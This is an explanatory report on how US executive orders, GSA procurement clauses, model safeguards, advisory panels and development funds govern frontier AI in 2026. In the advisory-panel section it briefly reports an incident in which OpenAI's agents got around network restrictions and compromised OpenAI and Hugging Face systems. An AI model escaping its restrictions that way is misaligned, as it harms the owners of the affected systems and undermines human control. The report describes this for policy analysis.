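# How executive orders, procurement, technical architecture, advisory panels and development funds govern frontier AI

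## What are the instruments of AI governance, and how do they differ?

AI governance is the ways governments, companies and international bodies try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence, and how the resulting systems behave. Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026, these include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in software.

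An instrument is a tool people use to try to change how AI is made, behaves or serves its users. Five instruments recur in disputes over frontier AI, above all in the United States: executive orders, procurement, technical architecture, advisory panels and development funds. They are poor substitutes for one another. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than binding law, yet carry no penalty for ignoring it.

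An arena is the setting in which somebody uses an instrument, with its own participants, rules and sanctions. The same dispute can move from one arena to another. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse a certain kind of request. Inside the company, that is a product decision. If a ministry wants to buy the model without the refusal, the two sides bargain over it in a contract negotiation, where the usual sanction is losing the deal. If one of them sues, a judge decides, under rules that neither side wrote. (Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no agreed hierarchy a regime complex, and rule-making spread over many independent centres polycentric; AI governance fits both descriptions.)

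### Five instruments, with an example of each

An executive order is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies, based on the Constitution or a law passed by Congress. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. A model that exceeds the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The framework is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence.

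Procurement is government buying, including the terms that sellers must accept. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US government, put a standard clause for large language models into effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause requires contractors to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of learning of a material violation, and bars them from training models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can suspend use of the model at any time. US agencies also have a blunter tool, the supply chain risk designation, which is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts.

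Technical architecture means the design choices in models, software, access systems and chips that make some uses possible and others hard. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the version of Astra most customers get will review code for security holes and patch them, but OpenAI said it will refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of an attack. Because the model withholds this help when a user asks for it, no official has to catch anyone afterwards.

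An advisory panel is a group of experts who study a question and report on it, without power to enforce their advice. The UN General Assembly established one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) got around network restrictions during training and testing, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The paper adds that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, which is also true of the panel.

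A development fund pays for AI capacity, including computers, research, training and help for firms that want to adopt the technology. For example, Prabhakar and colleagues record that Singapore budgeted S$1 billion over five years for AI and committed a further S$270 million to expand the National Supercomputing Centre and related training. Some funders pay only if the recipient meets a policy condition, an arrangement called conditional funding.

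### Hood's resources and Lessig's constraints

Two older schemes, neither of them made for AI, help to sort these instruments.

*The Tools of Government* (1983), by the British public administration scholar Christopher Hood, identifies four resources that a government can use: nodality (roughly, information), authority, treasure (money) and organisation. ICTlogy (2007), a blog with notes on a lecture by Hood's later co-author Helen Margetts, defines nodality as a position at the centre of social and information networks, and authority as the legal or official power to demand, forbid or adjudicate. It defines treasure as a stock of money or exchangeable goods, and organisation as a stock of people, buildings and equipment with which a government can act directly.

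*Christopher Hood* (Page and McLean, 2025), a memoir of Hood's work, stresses that a government can use each resource both as an "effector", to change something in the world, and as a "detector", to find out what is going on. The second use is easy to overlook in AI policy. The 72-hour notice in the GSA clause is a detector that the government obtains through procurement. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set reporting requirements for frontier developers (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026), using authority to gather information.

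In *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig started instead from the person being regulated and described four constraints on behaviour. Law works through the threat of punishment after the act, norms through the disapproval of other people in a community, and markets through price. The fourth constraint, architecture, is the world as a person finds it, such as a wall that blocks the view or a library with no ramp. Online, the equivalent of architecture is code, the software and hardware that set the terms of entry.

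Lessig's best illustration compares two university networks. At Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a socket and go online anonymously. At Harvard, only registered machines could connect, and the university could trace what each one did. Both networks ran on the same basic internet protocols, and an administrator had chosen each arrangement. Lessig concluded that the internet has no natural design, so choosing one is a political act. Code also differs from law in its timing. Tien writes in *Architectural Regulation and Social Norms* that law typically regulates after the fact, whereas code constrains in the present.

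Governments can also regulate indirectly, by using law to change the norms, prices or architecture that constrain people. Lessig's example was an FBI proposal to make manufacturers give government agencies a way into every encryption product. The law would have applied to the manufacturers and affected users only through the products, which would have let agencies read their messages.

Development funds are the easiest of the five instruments to classify. They are treasure in Hood's scheme and market in Lessig's, since a subsidy changes what the recipient pays for computing. An advisory panel has little besides nodality in Hood's scheme. Its closest match in Lessig's is norms, but it fits only loosely, because a community sanctions people who break its norms, and a panel's report gains that backing only if enough people take it up.

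Executive orders mostly direct the president's own administration. Page and McLean classify direct instructions to a government's employees as organisation, so these orders are not the pure authority, or pure law, that they appear to be. Orders often affect companies outside government through some other instrument. For example, FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* reports that one order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which makes the president's policy a condition of sale for developers.

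Procurement fits more than one category in each scheme. It uses treasure, because the government pays, and authority, because the government writes terms it can enforce. In Lessig's scheme, it would combine market and law to shape architecture. The GSA clause obliges contractors to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy and objectivity. The first draft, from March 2026, went further and would have prohibited contractors from refusing to produce outputs on the basis of their own discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026).

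Technical architecture fits Lessig's scheme exactly but hardly fits Hood's, because Hood listed the resources of a government and Astra's refusals belong to OpenAI. They could be classed under the company's own "organisation", but Hood's scheme would then cover anyone with power, not only states. That is probably the right amendment for frontier AI. Hood made modest claims for his classification. He asked whether sorting tools was more useful than collecting stamps, and Page and McLean report that his answer was mostly that it helps people make sense of complexity.

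### Points of influence on a model

"Architecture" covers several quite different places at which somebody can intervene, and it helps to follow a model from the chip to the user.

Training frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips, so whoever controls the chip supply has influence before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building on existing export controls by barring states without certified regulation of frontier AI from importing advanced chips.

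Initial training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Developers can influence the result by choosing the data, but repeating the training is too slow and expensive to be a good way to make quick corrections.

Post-training is further training that shapes how the model responds, including what it refuses. OpenAI describes the behaviour it intends in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the document contains a small set of hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb. The policy against abuse is a default, so a user who asks for a mocking roast should generally get one.

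A system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's request. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack of such instructions: the model's provider sets baseline rules, a business building on the model adds its own, and the user's preferences rank lowest. System prompts appeal to regulators because providers can change them quickly without retraining the model, and officials can read them. But controlling the wording does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what these instructions achieve. Some studies reported fewer unsafe outputs, while others found models still unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety directives.

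A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks some of them. Screening can also hinder honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Tiered access, which gives users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are, is one response to that problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's full cyber capabilities went first to a small group of testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government. In August, OpenAI had similarly offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of an earlier model, after many had met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

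Developers combine these measures. For Astra alone, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists training to refuse harmful requests, extra protections against misuse, monitoring that can halt suspicious activity, and restricted access. But several of these measures work only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's classifiers or access tiers, and a skilled user can train away some of the model's refusals.

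### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who holds it | Whom it binds | How fast it acts | How easily somebody can reverse it | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute or contract carries the order to them | Signature takes a day; agencies then need weeks or months | Easily: a later president can revoke it | Officials risk discipline or dismissal; companies can decline whatever is voluntary |
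| Procurement | The buying agency | Sellers that sign, and some of their subcontractors | Months for a standard clause, less for a single contract | Fairly easily for future purchases; signed contracts need a change or termination | The seller loses the sale, or the contract if it has already signed |
| Technical architecture | Model developers, cloud companies and chip suppliers | Everyone who uses the system, whether or not they agreed | At the moment of use; changing a prompt is quick, retraining is slow | Easily for prompts and access rules; hardly at all for downloaded weights | The user must evade the block or find another model |
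| Advisory panel | The body that appoints it | Nobody | Weeks to years per report | A new report can revise the advice | No formal penalty, perhaps some embarrassment |
| Development fund | Governments, development banks and international bodies | Recipients that accept the conditions | Often years from budget to working capacity | Easily for future payments, with difficulty for money already spent | The applicant goes without the money |

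Executive orders can be short-lived. Executive Order 14110 was revoked by another order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). The GSA clause took months to finalise, longer than it takes to sign an order. GSA issued a draft in March 2026, a revision in June and the final text on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause is still not a formal regulation. FedScoop describes it as a "class deviation", in effect a policy that stands until GSA rescinds it or codifies it through rulemaking.

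### Where statutes stand

Several of these five instruments depend on statutes. A president needs a legal basis for an order, and an agency spends money that a legislature has granted. The European Union has relied on statute most directly. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. As Prabhakar and colleagues set out, it imposes documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models and further duties where a model presents systemic risk.

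The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. In *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates thinks one is unlikely in the near term and expects Congress to keep to narrow measures like the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which criminalises the distribution of AI-generated intimate images without consent. In the absence of a federal statute, California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A bipartisan draft in Washington would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace them.

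Another instrument is soft law, meaning commitments, standards or guidance that no court enforces directly. The usual American example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It predates Executive Order 14110 and has outlasted it. K&L Gates observes that companies and agencies increasingly treat such frameworks as a baseline in procurement and contracting, so a firm may have to follow voluntary guidance in order to sell to them.

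## What can an executive order make an AI developer do?

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* notes that executive orders are addressed to officials in the executive branch. The president therefore cannot simply order OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over a model for testing, but he can order officials to use powers they already have, which may affect companies.

The best-known case on the limits of this power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress had given him that power. Lawyers now rely mostly on the concurring opinion, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress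 has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Congress has not authorised a licensing system for frontier models, so the president's power to create one by executive order would be uncertain at best.

That leaves a president three ways to reach a developer. He can invoke a statute that already lets the government make demands of companies, as Biden did in 2023. He can set conditions on what agencies buy, as Trump did in Executive Order 14319, on "unbiased" models. Or he can ask companies to agree, as Trump did in Executive Order 14409. (Executive Order 14365 has a different target, state AI laws.)

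### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required private companies training a large enough model to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

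"Large enough" meant trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, until the Commerce Department chose another figure. A computer doing 10^19 operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence, among other powers. A company that refused to report would therefore have been defying an act of Congress as well as the president. The duty covered only reporting, so a developer had to disclose alarming test results but could still release the model.

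Trump ended the duty without needing a vote in Congress, through Executive Order 14148, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, again without needing a vote, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

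Some voluntary arrangements from the same period lasted longer than the compulsory one. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that those agreements were still running in 2026, after the Trump administration renegotiated them, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed similar ones. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could look for dangerous abilities directly.

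### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. The order fairly clearly commands officials rather than developers, since it uses "shall" for officials and "would be able to" for developers.

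Most of the order directs government officials. Within 30 days, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue directives on defending civilian government systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The attorney general had to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. These are ordinary uses of an executive order and don't require any AI company's agreement.

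Section 3 covers frontier models. A developer that takes part would go through roughly the following sequence.

1. The developer approaches the government while a model is still under development and asks whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others.
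3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The government must protect the developer's secrets during this time.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.
5. The developer releases the model more widely whenever it chooses.

The 30-day period comes before release to the *other trusted partners*, although many news accounts describe it as coming before public release. The partners then need some time with the model, and the order sets no limit on how long that stage can last, so a developer that follows the whole sequence could wait considerably longer than a month before selling to everyone.

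The test for coverage is also quite different from Biden's. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* suggests that the classified benchmark could mark a move away from the computing thresholds the government had relied on. A computing threshold is crude, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in how well they hack. But a developer can work out in advance whether it will exceed a computing threshold, whereas it has to ask the NSA about a classified benchmark.

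According to The Next Web, Trump rejected an earlier draft on 21 May that went much further, imposing a mandatory 90-day review and giving the government formal authority to evaluate models. He worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also reports that an early unsigned draft was mandatory. It is hard to see what statute would have supported a general duty to submit models for a 90-day review, though the government has not published its legal analysis.

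Section 3(c) of the signed order removes that problem by disclaiming any power to require licences or permits. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reasonably concludes from this that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

Under the order's routine closing provisions, nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government, so a developer that gives the NSA a model cannot sue under the order if officials take 45 days instead of 30. Agencies must also pay for the work out of money Congress has already granted. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

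### What the government delivered by August

The framework and the benchmark were both due by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites a White House official as saying that the framework was ready on schedule. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details when the government invited them to a briefing on 4 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also cites an official confirming that the text was final, but does not describe its contents.

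Accounts of the meeting leave some doubt about whether the framework was final. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the companies were reviewing a current draft. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that more than a dozen companies attended and that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. Officials told them that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for the time being. This is a large exemption because developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it.

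The administration also told the companies that it would not publish the framework, though officials said at the same meeting that they would hold a public event to promote it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports an industry objection that companies not at the meeting may not volunteer for a process they know almost nothing about. The text was still secret as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

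Most of what outsiders have learned since then comes from a lawsuit. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's side, including its complaint that the government had disclosed no legal basis for the process. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson's reply that the government does not have to share information with the whole public merely because it is unclassified.

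On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But it did have to supply an index of what it was withholding, and the index is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small outlet's summary of the document, lists:

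- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May, with discussion involving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which the government cites as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The framework exists, and its date fits the official's claim about the deadline. The earliest of the messages came five weeks before that date, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the document that was supposed to explain how. The government says it is withholding the messages because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. It looks as though a laboratory submits a list of its customers and officials reply with the ones it may serve first,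 although the index does not describe the procedure.

As for the benchmark, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the NSA finished it on time or where it put the threshold.

### Which developers take part?

No public list shows which companies participated, and CBS News notes that they do not have to disclose it. OpenAI is the clearest case, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra. Forlini reports that OpenAI and Google had both previously given the government access to models before release. The summary of the index does not identify the recipients of the 28 messages.

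The five companies' CAISI agreements are weak evidence that they take part in the framework, because the two arrangements are separate and a company could have one without the other. They also differ in scope, since CAISI's evaluators look at national security risks in general, while the NSA's benchmark measures hacking. Attendance on 4 August is even weaker evidence, since Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, was there.

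### The Accord and Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House (2026) published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The same day he signed a one-page agreement with six technology executives, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is easy to confuse with the order.

The executive order mostly concerns terminology. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order directs the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. Neither directive requires anything of developers. The definition could matter later if Congress or an agency used it to decide which companies a rule covers.

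The promises to do with safety are in the Accord. Its signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. They committed their companies to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

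- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

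This resembles how large companies handle their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee, except that financial auditors work to common standards that somebody else has set. Business Standard notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company picks its own evaluator, and the signatories are to develop standards together at regular meetings.

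Several people who came to the White House that day did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives from Palantir, a data analysis company. Microsoft had already agreed to let CAISI test its models, so the missing signature does not necessarily mean the company objects to outside evaluation.

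The first version of the commitments had no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and set some dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | Milestone | How the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" |
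| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The signatories "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee meets to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do this |

These are modest targets. A company can meet the December ones by appointing some people and describing a plan. By the end of January it needs internal minimum standards, but it sets them itself, so two companies could both comply while holding their models to very different levels of safety. The board review, which would involve directors in compliance, has the softest wording of the four.

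### What happens if a company breaks its word?

The Accord contains no penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026), a Greek report on the signing, he also said the companies have an incentive to police themselves and one another because their future is at stake. This argument has some merit, since one laboratory's disaster could lead to regulation of them all. But rivals would need to know about a breach to police it, and the main evidence would be in audit reports that go to the offending company's own board.

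The Federal Trade Commission might offer a legal route to enforcement outside the Accord. It can act against deceptive business practices, and it has pursued companies that broke their published privacy promises. A laboratory that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one could face a similar complaint. But most of the Accord is too general to support such a complaint. For example, it would be very hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

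The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". InfoCom reports that after the meeting Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, criticised the reliance on self-regulation and asked Congress to require testing, evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced models.

### Are the voluntary terms really voluntary?

Critics with different politics think that Executive Order 14409 is compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase. According to a legal analysis from June, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*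 (2026), the pressure to take part comes from the risks of staying out, which are scrutiny on national security grounds and damage to a company's reputation.

Events soon gave this view some support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals. Anthropic temporarily shut off access to both and made changes to satisfy the government. 高 reports that at the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the customers one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the same outlet that the result was a system of soft compliance.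 In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk.

The opposite complaint, that the terms bind nobody, is plainly correct on the text. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Open-weight models are also exempt, so a developer can avoid the framework either by declining to take part or by publishing its weights.

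These two complaints are more compatible than they first appear. The Commerce Department compelled Anthropic through export controls, which rest on a statute and which officials could have used even if Trump had never signed Executive Order 14409. The order seems to add a regular channel for requests that companies have reason to take seriously, because they know what else the government can do. That pressure should be strongest on an American company that sells access to a closed model, has customers abroad and wants federal contracts. It should be much weaker on a developer of open-weight models, and close to zero on a foreign laboratory with no American business.

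The evidence for the "mandatory in practice" view is still fairly thin, though. It consists of two episodes in a single month, both before the framework was finished. There is no public example of a company that declined the review and then suffered for it, but because participation is secret, such a case might not have become public. Some companies also wanted the framework. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had been frustrated by inconsistent reviews and hoped the framework would make them more predictable. A company might agree to a known 30-day process because it prefers that to a sudden order from the Commerce Department, in which case its consent is real but not entirely free.

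There is even less reason to think the Accord involves hidden compulsion. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out without any reported consequence, and nobody has yet had to deal with a missed deadline.

The informality disadvantages companies as well as the public. Under a licensing statute, a developer could read the test and would normally have some way to appeal a refusal. Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold is classified, the framework is secret and developers gain no right that a court will enforce. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that the government could use its role in choosing early customers against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was an obvious example of such a company, since the Defense Department had already labelled it a supply chain risk.

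Secrecy also defeats much of the purpose of testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a laboratory's claims, which it cannot do if the criteria or the evaluators are secret. The commentary accepts that some test details could help attackers and should stay classified, but calls for narrower secrecy, with a public definition of a covered model.

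Some of the alternatives would give the review a firmer legal footing. 高 reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting, asking for the assessment criteria and for legislation to replace shifting instructions. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms help police their own industry. Congress passed a law that generally requires brokers to belong to that body to do business with the public.

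## How does government buying change what a model does?

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tries to use government purchasing to change the answers that language models give. Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) lists these as "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers that don't sell to the government don't have to follow them. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks the principles, the order tells the agency to make the vendor pay for removing the model.

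Turning "ideological neutrality" into contract wording that a contracting officer could enforce took fourteen months and three attempts.

### From the order to a contract clause

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, had already issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) connects M-25-22 with a wider federal policy against vendor lock-in, where an agency stays with a supplier because moving its data elsewhere would be too hard. In December 2025 OMB added guidance on the neutrality order. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this guidance imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies.

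GSA was the natural agency to write the contract language because it manages contracts that many other agencies buy through. One of these is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose terms GSA has negotiated in advance.

GSA released its first draft of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026 as part of an update to the Schedule. Industry immediately objected to the clause's breadth and to GSA's informal rulemaking process, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA postponed the clause and published a heavily revised draft on 17 June, this time for all the contracts it administers.

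*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing in part that the agency has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. GSA still issued the final text on 28 September.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
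| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data, with exceptions for common office products and incidental use | The government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | A duty to ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
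| Foreign components | Prohibited | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models but may include incidental foreign components that pose no control risk | Contractors must maximise use of US-developed and US-operated systems, and disclose changes made for a foreign government |
| Permitted government uses | Any lawful purpose, with no refusals based on the vendor's own policies | The purposes and scope of the contract or order | A licence to use the model |
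| Subcontractors | The contractor answers for every provider's compliance with the whole clause | Four supplier roles, each with its own companion clause | Duties pass to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Open-weight models | No separate category | No separate category | A defined category, without the exception that fully open models get from passing on foreign-control terms |

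### Neutrality

The neutrality term became stricter in the June draft and was later weakened. In March, contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model was truthful and did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June draft dropped the example, but it also dropped "commercial efforts", as Pullin and colleagues point out, so contractors had to ensure compliance rather than only make efforts to. It also listed the ways a model could become slanted, including through the choice of training data, later fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents the model retrieves while answering.

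A duty to ensure neutrality is very hard to meet, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and a contractor that resells another company's model usually can't retrain it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, told GSA that such contractors generally cannot guarantee neutrality.

The final clause differs considerably from the June version. It requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity, though the model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A contractor can therefore defend itself with records of its testing and corrections, even if the model has produced a slanted answer.

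But the executive order still binds agencies. Will's later article, *'Hallelujah'* (2026), reports that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was delighted by the removal and thought it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was also pleased, but he warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure a vendor, albeit with less room than under the earlier drafts.

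### The licence for any lawful purpose

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The same paragraph would have banned refusals based on a vendor's own policies, and the clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. Executive Order 14319 did not call for such a licence. Venable notes that the licence was closer to a condition Anthropic had rejected in its dispute with the Defense Department. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the draft as part of a broader push to use contract terms to influence how developers design and deploy AI.

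GSA's March text specified that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. The ban plainly covered refusals caused by a system prompt or a safeguard classifier, because a vendor can rewrite the prompt or switch off the classifier without touching the weights. But refusals learned in post-training are stored in the weights. On a literal reading, such a refusal could breach the contract even though the vendor had no duty to make the change that would reliably remove it.

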